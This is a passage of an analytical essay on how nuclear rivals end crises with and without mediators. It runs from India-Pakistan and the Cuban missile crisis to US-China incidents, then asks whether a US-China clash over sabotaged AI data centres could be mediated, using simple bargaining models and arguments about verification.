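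Most forecasts are gloomy. The American scholar Elizabeth Threlkeld, in a Foreign Affairs article excerpted in QOSHE's *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026), expects the next crisis to be more destructive and harder for Washington to manage. The Indian and Pakistani militaries have both concluded that they must strike faster, farther and in greater volume, and both seem increasingly sure that heavier conventional fighting would not turn nuclear. Threlkeld thinks precision weapons may make deliberate nuclear use less likely than a ground war would, but that new weapons and targets raise the risk of nuclear use through a misunderstanding.

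Clary also expects another crisis. He told Reuters, in the report BusinessWorld carried, that India and Pakistan should not conclude from 2025 that they can fight without the war going nuclear. The Indian analyst Jaishankar writes in *China, Pakistan, and the Prospects of War* that a limited war between them is perhaps more likely in the next three years than at any time in the previous 25.

Both governments have made it harder for themselves to hold back. Modi has said he will treat militants and their sponsors alike, and Pakistan's military has promised to answer any attack in kind, Crisis Group reports. A small group of gunmen could therefore set off a war that neither government planned.

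Yusuf and Zeb worry most about an India that has nuclear weapons ready for use, feels political pressure to attack and believes that outsiders will take its side. They also think Pakistan might one day strike first, in response to militant attacks that it blames on India. They expect that both countries would make more nuclear threats if no credible mediator were available.

### Indian anger at American claims of credit

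Trump's boasts about the 2025 ceasefire have made it politically harder for an Indian leader to accept American help. The India Forum's *India and Pakistan* describes a backlash from the opposition and from Modi's own supporters, many of whom had believed India was winning. The government called the ceasefire a "pause" and let journalists know they should not use the word "ceasefire". An American request gave Sharif political cover to retreat in 1999, but being seen to stop at Trump's request embarrasses Modi.

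Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn* (2026) reports that Threlkeld thinks Trump's comments will make mediation harder, and that *The Washington Post* gave a similar warning. NZIIA's *The next India-Pakistan crisis could spiral out of control* predicts that strained ties with Washington will tempt India to choose force over diplomacy.

The damage may be limited, because India has long used mediation privately while rejecting it in public. A quieter American president could probably still mediate privately. A less dependable mediator might even make both governments more careful, if they noticed the change in time.

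But Pakistan's and India's expectations may now be diverging. Dawn reports an assessment by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, that American ties with Pakistan have strengthened since the conflict and that India suspects Washington of favoring Pakistan. Pakistan may therefore take more risks because it expects Washington to step in, while India may become slower to respond to American mediation.

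## How have the largest nuclear powers ended crises with no stronger state above them?

India and Pakistan could expect a stronger country to step in when a crisis became dangerous. The United States, the Soviet Union and China could not expect this in crises with one another, because no outsider had the power to coerce both sides. They had to bargain directly, sometimes with help from intermediaries who had no power over either side.

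### Cuba, 1962: the letters and the secret trade

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. For six days he and a small group of advisers debated what to do, without the Soviets knowing that he had found out. Some advisers wanted an immediate air strike and invasion, but on 22 October Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" to keep further weapons from reaching the island.

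Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, bargained mainly by letter. They had no direct telephone line, and the Americans first heard of two crucial Soviet messages from public broadcasts. On 26 October Khrushchev suggested withdrawing the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. That day a Soviet air-defence missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a massive air strike within two days.

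President Kennedy's reply accepted the terms of the first letter and did not mention Turkey. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* that, according to Robert Kennedy, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey. The president would need four or five months to withdraw the missiles, and he could not discuss it publicly because a unilateral announcement would tear NATO apart. Robert Kennedy asked for an answer the next day but stressed that this was a request and not an ultimatum.

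The Jupiters had little military value. Kennedy had tried to get them out of Turkey the year before, and Khrushchev, in memoirs quoted by the National Security Archive, called the pledge to remove them "symbolic" because the rockets were already obsolete. The trade could hurt Kennedy politically, but secrecy prevented most of the harm. Dobrynin reported on 30 October that when Khrushchev set out the Turkish understanding in a letter, Robert Kennedy handed it back and asked to keep the matter oral. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, admitted in 1989 that he had cut the trade out of it.

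The trade may not have decided the outcome. According to *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009), the fullest study of the UN's part in the crisis, Khrushchev told his colleagues on the morning of 28 October that they had to retreat to save the world. Dobrynin's report of the meeting arrived later and strengthened a decision that Khrushchev had already made out of fear of an American invasion.

No third party guaranteed either promise. Khrushchev had to trust Kennedy to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and the last ones did not leave until April 1963. The Americans wanted UN inspectors in Cuba, but Fidel Castro refused to admit them, so Soviet crews uncovered the departing missiles on their decks and let American ships and aircraft count them. Kennedy lifted the quarantine on 20 November 1962, after Khrushchev also agreed to withdraw Soviet bombers from Cuba.

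Messages sent directly between the capitals did not always reach the forces at sea. The State Department told Moscow that the US Navy would drop practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. Nobody passed this on to the submarine crews, according to evidence published by the National Security Archive (2008), and the explosions alarmed them. Four of the submarines near the quarantine line carried nuclear torpedoes.

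### How much difference did U Thant make?

U Thant, a Burmese diplomat and the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, had no means of rewarding or punishing either superpower. Almost half the UN's members, most of them non-aligned, urged him to intervene. On 24 October, a few hours after the quarantine began, he asked Khrushchev to suspend arms shipments and Kennedy to suspend the quarantine for two or three weeks while they talked.

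During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans tried to get UN Acting Secretary-General U Thant to delay his appeal. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Kennedy that the appeal was "a very dangerous message". *Modifying "a very dangerous message"* (Catterall, 2014) explains that Macmillan thought no unpoliced agreement was possible with a government that had just lied about its missiles. The appeal would also have ended the quarantine while leaving the missiles in place.

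Kennedy soon used Thant to send Khrushchev a proposal. Late that night, after receiving a hostile new letter from Khrushchev, Kennedy told an official that he wanted the Soviets to be able to stop their ships without looking as if they had "completely crawled down". At 10:30 the next morning, the US ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, gave Thant a typed page listing what he should say to Khrushchev. Dorn and Pauk found the page in the UN archives. Thant sent a second appeal at 2:26 that afternoon, seven minutes after the United States had formally answered his first. His message to Khrushchev followed the American text almost word for word, asking him to keep his ships out of the interception area for a limited time. Thant separately asked Kennedy to avoid a confrontation.

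Khrushchev had accepted Thant's request by the next morning. Two days earlier he had told Kennedy that he could not instruct Soviet captains to obey the American navy. Accepting much the same request from Thant allowed him to appear reasonable. Publishers Weekly's *The Peacemaker*, a review of a biography by Thant's grandson, describes this as Thant's method throughout the crisis: he restated each side's demands as UN initiatives so that neither lost face.

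The National Security Archive's evidence, from research by the journalist Michael Dobbs, shows that early on 23 October Moscow ordered 16 missile-carrying ships to turn back, more than a day before Thant's first appeal. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise dates the order to shortly after Kennedy's speech. Stevenson later told a Senate committee that Thant's intervention had led to the diversion of the Soviet ships, but it cannot have caused the most important ones to turn back. Thant did give Khrushchev a more dignified explanation for a retreat already under way.

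Thant's second appeal more plausibly made a difference, because it concerned the tankers and other ships that Khrushchev had allowed to sail on. Kennedy was under pressure to board one of them, the *Bucharest*. But the Soviets did not fully comply. Catterall notes that some ships were still heading for the quarantine line on 27 October, despite Soviet assurances to Thant, and the Americans asked Thant to tell Moscow exactly where the line was.

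Thant also gave the Americans a reason to wait. Kennedy told Macmillan that he did not want to fight a Soviet ship while Thant was arranging for the Soviets to stay away. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, made the same argument for delaying night flights with flares and a ban on fuel shipments to Cuba. But Kennedy was already inclined to be patient. On the morning of 24 October, before Thant had written to anyone, Kennedy ordered the aircraft carrier *Essex* to leave the Soviet ships alone and give them time to turn round.

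Thant may have contributed most to the terms of the settlement. On 24 October he suggested in the Security Council that the Soviets might remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev proposed the same exchange two days later. Thant said he had taken the idea from a speech by Cuba's president, but the historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow think a Soviet official may have suggested it to him. If so, both leaders were using him to raise ideas they did not want to propose themselves.

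Kennedy was ready to turn to Thant again over the missiles in Turkey. On 27 October he had Rusk give Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, a statement to pass to Thant if Rusk gave the signal. Thant would then have publicly proposed trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, and Kennedy could have accepted as a favour to the UN what he would not concede openly to Khrushchev. Khrushchev accepted the American terms the next day, so Kennedy never needed the plan.

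Historians disagree more about how well Thant is remembered than about whether he helped. Thant Myint-U (2025), in *U Thant helped save the world from nuclear war in 1962*, says that his grandfather was often unwilling or unable to take credit because of his position, while governments were eager to claim it. The historian Piers Brendon denies that Thant is forgotten but agrees that his mediation was important. Keller (2019), in *‘Responsibility of the Great Ones’*, gives part of the credit for the peaceful outcome to Latin American governments and citizens, who worked through the UN and the Organization of American States.

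Thant helped mainly by providing face-saving cover, as Clinton did for Nawaz Sharif in 1999. Clinton also threatened to blame Sharif in public. Thant had no means of threatening either leader, so he could help only because both were already looking for a way to stop.

### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

The border fighting of 1969 was much bloodier. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, or Damansky, a small island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. The Soviets used tanks and heavy artillery in a larger battle there on 15 March. Dozens of Soviet soldiers died in the two clashes, and estimates of Chinese losses vary widely. China had tested its first nuclear weapon only in 1964, and its arsenal was tiny compared with the Soviet one.

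Moscow and Beijing still had a direct telephone line from friendlier times. On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to call the Chinese leaders on it. The Chinese operator called him a revisionist and refused to connect him. China then told the Soviets to send any message through ordinary diplomatic channels.

In August Soviet troops wiped out a Chinese unit on the border of Xinjiang, in China's far west, and Soviet officials began to hint at an attack on China's nuclear sites. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to such an attack. He may have been testing American opinion. The Soviets may also have expected such questions to leak and frighten China into negotiating.

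The United States signaled that it would object. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, recalls in his memoirs that President Nixon told his advisers that month that letting China be "smashed" would be against American interests. At the end of August, CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out its allies about a strike. On 5 September, Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson said in a speech that Washington would not take sides but would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a massive breach of the peace.

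Six days later Kosygin met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport. The Soviets had asked for a meeting while Kosygin was in Hanoi after the death of Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader. China's answer came so late that Kosygin had already reached Soviet Central Asia and turned back. In more than three hours of talks, the two men agreed to leave the border as it was for the time being, avoid armed clashes and open negotiations. China still feared a surprise attack and moved many of its leaders out of Beijing in October, just before the negotiations began. The two countries did not settle most of the eastern border until 1991.

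In this crisis the United States somewhat resembled Crawford's "pivot", a state that deters an attack by leaving open which side it will help. It was strong enough to worry Moscow, and its interest in China was growing. But it promised China nothing, had no embassy in Beijing, and played no part in arranging the airport meeting. Kosygin had been trying to talk since March, long before any American signal.

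Nobody has established that the Soviets had decided to strike, so we cannot say that the United States stopped them. The American warnings may have made a strike less attractive. Fear of the Soviet Union better explains why China agreed to talk, and the two premiers worked out the terms themselves.

### Belgrade, Hainan and the balloon

The United States and China have had several crises since the Cold War, with much less violence. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. A hotline had linked the two presidents for about a year, but Jiang Zemin at first would not take Clinton's call.

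*Avoiding the Abyss* (Swaine, 2024), a study of how China and the United States handle crises, faults China for refusing to communicate at first and for orchestrating attacks on American diplomatic buildings. It faults the United States for expressing "regret" when an early apology might have calmed things. Tension began to fall after Clinton apologised on 10 and 13 May and ordered US missions in China to lower their flags. Later that year the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. Many Chinese still believe that the bombing was deliberate.

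On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. Each government blamed the other's pilot. Swaine, who is American, attributes the collision to a dangerous manoeuvre by the Chinese pilot.

The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, negotiated the crew's release with the Chinese foreign ministry. In a letter to the foreign minister, he wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for its plane entering Chinese airspace and landing without verbal clearance, but he did not accept blame for the collision. Chinese officials could therefore tell their public that the United States had apologised, while American officials could deny it. The United States got the plane back, disassembled,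 in July.

In late January 2023 a Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska and then crossed the continental United States. Washington said the balloon was spying, while Beijing said it was a weather balloon blown off course. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

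Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, had postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon. He met China's top diplomat in Munich two weeks after the shootdown and made the trip in June. Senior military contacts resumed only after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November. Both governments were able to let the dispute fade without any particular concession because nobody had been hurt and China had not responded with force.

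### Time, channels and the amount of force

| Crisis | Who carried messages | What ended it | How long it took | Force used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | The leaders by letter; Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin; Thant | Public promise not to invade Cuba; secret promise to remove the Jupiters | Six days from Kennedy's speech to Khrushchev's acceptance | Naval quarantine; one American plane shot down |
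| Sino-Soviet border, 1969 | Diplomats, then Kosygin and Zhou in person | Both left the border as it was and agreed to talks | Six months from the first clash to the airport meeting | Ground battles with tanks and artillery |
| Belgrade, 1999 | Diplomats, then the two presidents | American apologies, later compensation | About a week for the worst of it | One air strike on an embassy; three people killed |
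| EP-3, 2001 | Prueher and the Chinese foreign ministry | A letter that each side could interpret its own way | Eleven days | None intended; one pilot killed in a collision |
| Balloon, 2023 | Diplomats; the defence ministers did not speak | No clear concession | A week until the shootdown, months to restore contacts | One missile fired at an uncrewed balloon |

The rivals settled four of these crises by bargaining directly, without a powerful mediator, while the balloon affair faded without a settlement. In 1962, 1999 and 2001 the United States could offer concessions that hurt its pride more than its security, such as an apology or the removal of obsolete missiles. It kept its promise to remove the Jupiter missiles secret and worded the EP-3 letter vaguely, which made both easier to defend at home. In 1969 the two sides left the border as it was, so neither had to give up land.

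Bargaining took time, which the two sides had in most of these cases because there was little shooting. Kennedy took six days to decide on his first move. By contrast, India and Pakistan went from their first strikes to missile attacks on air bases in three days in May 2025. The Soviet Union and China were an exception because they had months to talk even while their troops fought. But they were fighting over remote stretches of border, and it still took a threat to China's nuclear sites to produce a meeting.

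None of the three US–China incidents involved an attack on either country's homeland that the attacker acknowledged as deliberate. Washington called the embassy bombing a mistake, the EP-3 collision was an accident whichever side caused it, and the Americans shot down the balloon over their own waters. Apologizing for an accident is much easier than backing down after a deliberate strike, so these incidents provide little evidence of how the two countries would behave after such a strike.

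In 1950 China warned repeatedly that it would fight if American troops advanced into North Korea. It sent one of these warnings through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, whom Washington distrusted. American leaders thought China was bluffing, and the two armies were soon fighting. In the 1960s, American leaders took similar warnings about Vietnam seriously. Swaine describes a tacit understanding that China would not send troops into the war if the United States kept its own troops in the South. China had no nuclear weapons in 1950, so Korea was not a war between nuclear rivals, but it shows how disastrous it can be to disbelieve a warning.

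### Swaine's criticisms of US–China crisis management

Washington and Beijing have set up many channels since the 1990s. They reached a maritime military agreement in 1998, opened a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, and started a working group on crisis communication in 2019. In 2026 they agreed to add a channel for AI incidents.

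Michael Swaine, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, thinks these measures are useful but far too narrow. He argues that they amount to rules of the road for ships and aircraft and do little to prepare the senior leaders who would make decisions in a serious crisis. In *How to Stop the United States and China from Sliding into War* (2024), he calls the hotline and the military talks "woefully inadequate" and criticises both governments for leaving the subject mostly to their defence officials.

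The two governments also disagree about what the talks are for. The Americans want to stop a crisis from escalating once it has begun, while the Chinese want to discuss its causes, by which they largely mean American policy on Taiwan and American military activity near China. Chinese officers suspect that "guardrails" would make it safer for the United States to continue that activity.

According to Swaine's crisis manual, *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* (Quincy Institute, 2026), Chinese leaders leave calls unanswered until they have agreed on what caused the crisis, how to handle it and how they want it to end. Separate military and civilian intelligence systems slow them down, as does junior officials' reluctance to report bad news. Americans tend to take the silence as hostility. They also tend to propose an early call between the two presidents, which can force China's leader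 to take a rigid public position before his government has decided what it wants.

This fits 1999 and 2001 better than 2023, when China gave a political reason for refusing Austin's call and kept senior military contacts closed for months. Faster decision-making would not have helped much if China was withholding contact as punishment. Swaine thinks the Chinese system has probably become quicker under Xi, but that Xi's purges have left fewer people willing to challenge him or be seen negotiating a concession.

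Much of his evidence comes from more than 15 years of dialogues and simulated crises with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. These participants know their system well, but they would not make the decisions in a real crisis, and a simulation carries none of the real dangers. Existing channels have also worked at least once in a real crisis. In October 2020 Chinese leaders feared that the United States would attack before its presidential election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to assure him that it would not.

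Swaine's main proposals include a joint set of crisis guidelines, which unofficial negotiators have agreed on but the governments have not. He also wants a "non-conversation" channel, in which one or two trusted people on each side, ideally former officials, could speak frankly without committing their governments. Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had a similar channel in 1962, though both were in office. Former American and Chinese officials told Swaine that such a channel had helped during past tensions, but by August 2026 the two countries no longer had one.

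## Would a US–China clash over AI compute have the same off-ramp?

The crises that the United States and China have settled since the end of the Cold War started with a mid-air collision, a balloon and what Washington called a bombing error. A clash over AI compute would more likely start with a deliberate act by one government.

The best-known argument for expecting such a clash comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to dominate every other state, so they expect rivals to threaten any project that comes close to building it. The threats would begin with covert sabotage and could extend to open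 cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and hope that fear of sabotage will keep either side from making a bid for dominance.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja say the most dangerous step is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of such a cycle were arguably already visible, because AI coding agents had become crucial to building AI.

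Several critics doubt that MAIM would keep the peace. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike. He fears a "hair-trigger" balance in which each side misreads the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if defences improved enough to stop covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

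In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that sabotage or the threat of it will delay American AI by at least six months. He multiplies three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China comes to expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it then acts, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down.

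Delaney, Mazarr, and Hendrycks and Khoja mostly ask whether an attack would happen and whether threatening one would deter anyone. Delaney expects there to be time for negotiation but does not say who would arrange it, and the others do not consider an outside mediator. One has to infer from South Asian and Cold War crises what a mediator could do.

### A damaged data centre

Suppose an American data centre fails while a company is training its most advanced model there. Washington concludes that China sabotaged it and threatens to disable a Chinese data centre within a week. Beijing denies responsibility and promises to retaliate against any attack. Both governments would like to stop, but neither wants to look weak.

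Almost any government could carry messages between the United States and China. The two countries have embassies and hotlines, but Chinese leaders have tended to leave American calls unanswered early in a crisis. They might still meet a visiting foreign minister from a third country.

A mediator does not need much power to provide face-saving cover either, as U Thant showed in 1962. The president could postpone the reprisal at the request of the UN secretary-general. The two governments might also save face without a mediator. Delaney points out that the United States could slow its AI development and cite its own safety worries, without admitting that China had forced it to.

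Intelligence is harder for an outsider to supply. Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images show roughly how much capacity a data centre has, but not what algorithms it is running or how capable the resulting AI is. The United States and China probably know more about each other's projects than any third country does. An outsider could add something only if it had its own evidence, perhaps because the attack had passed through its networks.

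It is also hard to see who could vouch for either side, because neither Washington nor Beijing depends on another government the way Musharraf depended on the United States when he made his pledge in June 2002. Delaney observes that states normally lose trade and military cooperation when they break a treaty, but that a state with a decisive lead in AI might no longer care about those losses.

Imposing penalties is the hardest part of a mediator's role to fill, and the most plausible candidates are the countries that supply the chip industry. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that American firms such as NVIDIA depend on TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands to produce most advanced AI chips. The three governments could, in theory, threaten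 to withhold chips or chipmaking machines from whichever side refused to stop.

All three rely on the United States for military support, so they are unlikely to threaten it. American export controls already limit what China can buy, which leaves the three with less to withhold. Chips already installed in data centres would keep running, so a cutoff would take effect slowly.

### Yusuf's four conditions

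Yusuf limited his theory to regional rivals with greater powers above them, so it does not predict brokered bargaining between the United States and China. Applying his four conditions to these two countries goes beyond his claims, but it helps show what they would lack.

His first condition was a third party that feared nuclear war enough to take the lead. Many governments would fear a war between the United States and China, but they might not expect damage to a data centre to start one. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. In May 2025, even missile strikes deep inside Pakistan did not immediately persuade Vance that the fighting was America's business. A mediator that was alarmed would still lack the power that the United States had in South Asia.

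The second condition, that outside powers do not compete, would probably fail because of Russia. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Russia might therefore want the quarrel to continue. Washington would also have to consider whether it was Russia that had damaged the data centre.

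Third, Yusuf found that outside powers had set aside their other interests to end each crisis. That would be difficult here, because most governments care who leads in AI and whether the leader can control it. Hendrycks and Khoja write that even allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned if a state let AI design its own successors. Some governments might use the crisis to press both countries to slow down. A slowdown might be worthwhile, but it would be much harder to agree on than a promise to stop attacking data centres.

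The fourth condition was that the mediator had working channels to both sides and that each side believed the mediator had leverage over the other. Many countries could provide the channels, but none could meet the leverage requirement, and brokered bargaining makes little sense without it. Washington and Beijing would have no reason to compete for the support of a country like Brazil, as India and Pakistan did for American support. They would also have no third party to count on to stop the escalation, which might make both more cautious about attacking first.

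### Knowing whether the sabotage has stopped

After a ceasefire between armies, each side can usually tell whether the other is still shooting, but sabotage is less obvious. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes in the Perry World House volume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but that smaller attacks could be hard to trace. Attacks that are easy to hide may also do less damage, which limits what an attacker can gain.

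Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution. The risk of sabotage can discourage a dangerous project even if its developers never learn who was responsible. This may be true for deterrence, but to end a clash the United States would need to know whom to ask to stop and whether they had stopped.

Suppose China promises to stop, and Washington sees a 20 per cent chance that China will secretly carry on. In a given month, American data centres have a 10 per cent chance of a serious unexplained failure if China has stopped, and a 50 per cent chance if China hasn't. After one such failure, the probability that China is cheating rises to 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 56 per cent. A single accident could convince American officials that China had probably broken its word.

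A US–China clash over AI compute could involve an attack that neither government ordered. Before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* warned that a third party might misuse an autonomous cyber tool. Leaders would then need a way to find out whether the attack was official policy, a machine's error or deliberate manipulation.

Secret access to a rival's computers might also lead both sides to expect to win. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. In the scenario, China could correct American overconfidence by revealing how deeply it had penetrated American data centres, but the Americans would then repair the damage and China would lose its advantage. This is a version of Fearon's information problem, in which a state cannot prove its strength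 without giving some of it up.

Uncertainty could also help the two governments stop escalating. Just as Pakistan denied that India's 2016 raid had happened, the United States could announce that a cooling fault had damaged the data centre. That would be harder once the United States had publicly accused China, so the off-ramp would be easiest to use in the first few days.

### A ceasefire that leaves the race running

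When India and Pakistan stopped firing in May 2025, neither could expect to become vastly stronger within a few months. A ceasefire over AI compute might end the sabotage while both sides kept training models, and the leading side could use the time to extend its lead. The trailing side might then prefer to fight at once. Fearon described this commitment problem in 1995, and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) developed it, showing that bargaining can break down when power shifts quickly relative to what the rising side can offer in the meantime.

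In the earlier bargaining example, A and B were equally likely to win a war that would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, so fighting was worth 0.4 to A. Now suppose the prize yields its value over time, with a tenth arriving during a ceasefire. B keeps training throughout the ceasefire, and A's chance of winning a later war falls to 0.2. Fighting later would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 of the remaining value to A, so B would have no reason to offer A more than that.

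B could try to persuade A to wait by giving it everything that arrives during the ceasefire. A would still get only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, less than half of what it expects from fighting now. A lasting equal split would leave both better off than war, but B would have no reason to honour the split once B was stronger.

| A's chance of winning after the ceasefire | Most that A can expect from the ceasefire | Value to A of fighting now | A's better choice |
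|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 | Ceasefire |
| 0.45 | 0.415 | 0.40 | Ceasefire |
| 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.40 | Fight |
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | Fight |

With these numbers, A fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about seven percentage points. How fast AI progress changes the balance of power therefore matters more than who is ahead when the ceasefire begins.

Delaney applies Fearon's argument to AI. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, after which nobody could hold it to its earlier promises. A reader who had also studied the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, because the country would still struggle to eliminate its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

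The two sides could avoid the problem by agreeing to stop training as well. If B kept its word, an equal split would be worth 0.5 to A. If B secretly went on training, A would get half of what arrived during the ceasefire and then a tenth of the rest, or 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14. A would accept the halt only if it thought B was at least about 72 per cent likely to keep its word.

A threat of sabotage may not be enough to make B stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, including Mazarr, object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still steer a determined state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on defences. That would slow the race, but the side that is behind would still have reason to worry about a ceasefire.

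### Promises that are hard to check

A mediator can vouch for a promise to stop training only if someone can check it, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart, so inspectors would need extensive access to the systems themselves. Inspecting an advanced AI model could expose its algorithms and training data, and through them military weaknesses and commercial secrets, whereas inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. A guarantor would need this access from both governments, which would be very reluctant to grant it.

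Brundage is more hopeful, because a chip can perform only so many computations per second and few companies make the most advanced ones. Inspectors might be able to account for most of a country's computing use and reduce the unexplained remainder to an acceptable level. But he concedes that external signals alone are unlikely to distinguish authorized from unauthorized use. He also notes that past arms control agreements took years to research, negotiate and put into practice. Such a system could help end a crisis only if the two governments had set it up beforehand.

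The United States and China have little incentive to open their data centres to inspectors while each hopes to win the AI race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports the common objection that each state would be tempted to break a joint moratorium on superintelligence, and lists the lack of verification among the practical obstacles. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will accept inspections because they fear sabotage, but an actual attack could just as easily persuade governments to keep inspectors out.

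Brundage notes that data centres on foreign soil make it harder to work out who controls how much compute, and one can infer that they would also complicate mediation in a crisis. If an attack damaged a rival's data centre in a third country, the host country would have been attacked on its own territory. Its police would control the evidence, and its government might want compensation or revenge. It could also enforce a halt at the site by cutting off the power, which most outsiders could not do. But neither side would be likely to treat it as a neutral mediator, because it would be both a victim of the attack and the host of one rival's data centre.

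### The case that no mediator is needed

Fearon doubts that AI would create a commitment problem large enough to justify a preventive attack. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he argues that even very advanced AI would not free a state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. The state would have to destroy all of its rival's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, in an operation it could never properly test. The rival could respond with decoys or new ways of delivering weapons. North Korea's nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion by the United States, despite its minuscule economy.

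If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI would lose wealth and influence but could still defend its survival. Nuclear weapons also make fighting much less attractive. If war reduced A's payoff by 0.45 instead of the 0.1 in the earlier example, fighting now would be worth only 0.05 to A. A would then accept a ceasefire that gave it the first tenth of the prize and nothing afterwards.

A commentary by the research group LawAI also treats nuclear deterrence as the most important element of the AI race. It argues that the winner will not rule the world if AI leaves deterrence intact, and that everyone is in danger, whoever wins, if AI undermines it.

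Leaders might not see it that way in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quick to attack. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. His argument is therefore more reassuring about conquest than about a limited exchange of attacks on data centres.

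Economic ties let the United States and China hurt each other directly, which could replace some of the penalties that a mediator would otherwise have to threaten. In the *Balancing Acts* roundtable by Beckley, Gvosdev and colleagues, Josh Freedman writes that China still relies heavily on exports and that its leaders are preoccupied with growth, so the prospect of sanctions can deter them. Terry Cooke adds that China's control of rare earths, which many high-technology products need, helped force the Trump administration to rethink its approach to the chip trade.

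But trade may seem unimportant to a government that fears for its survival. According to Cooke, American policy has also made China work harder to build its own chip industry. As the two economies separate, each country will have less to lose from cutting off trade.

The United States and China also talk more than India and Pakistan, which needed a broker partly because their leaders would not speak to each other. Biden and Xi started a formal dialogue on AI in November 2023, and in 2024 both governments said humans would keep control of nuclear launch decisions, as CSIS recounts. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026.

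Leaders who meet regularly have less need for a third party to carry messages, but an attack could come between scheduled summits. In the 2025 roundtable, Shannon Vaughn called the breakdown of military dialogue between the United States and China "dangerously short-sighted". Even with good contacts, Washington would not know whether to believe a Chinese denial.

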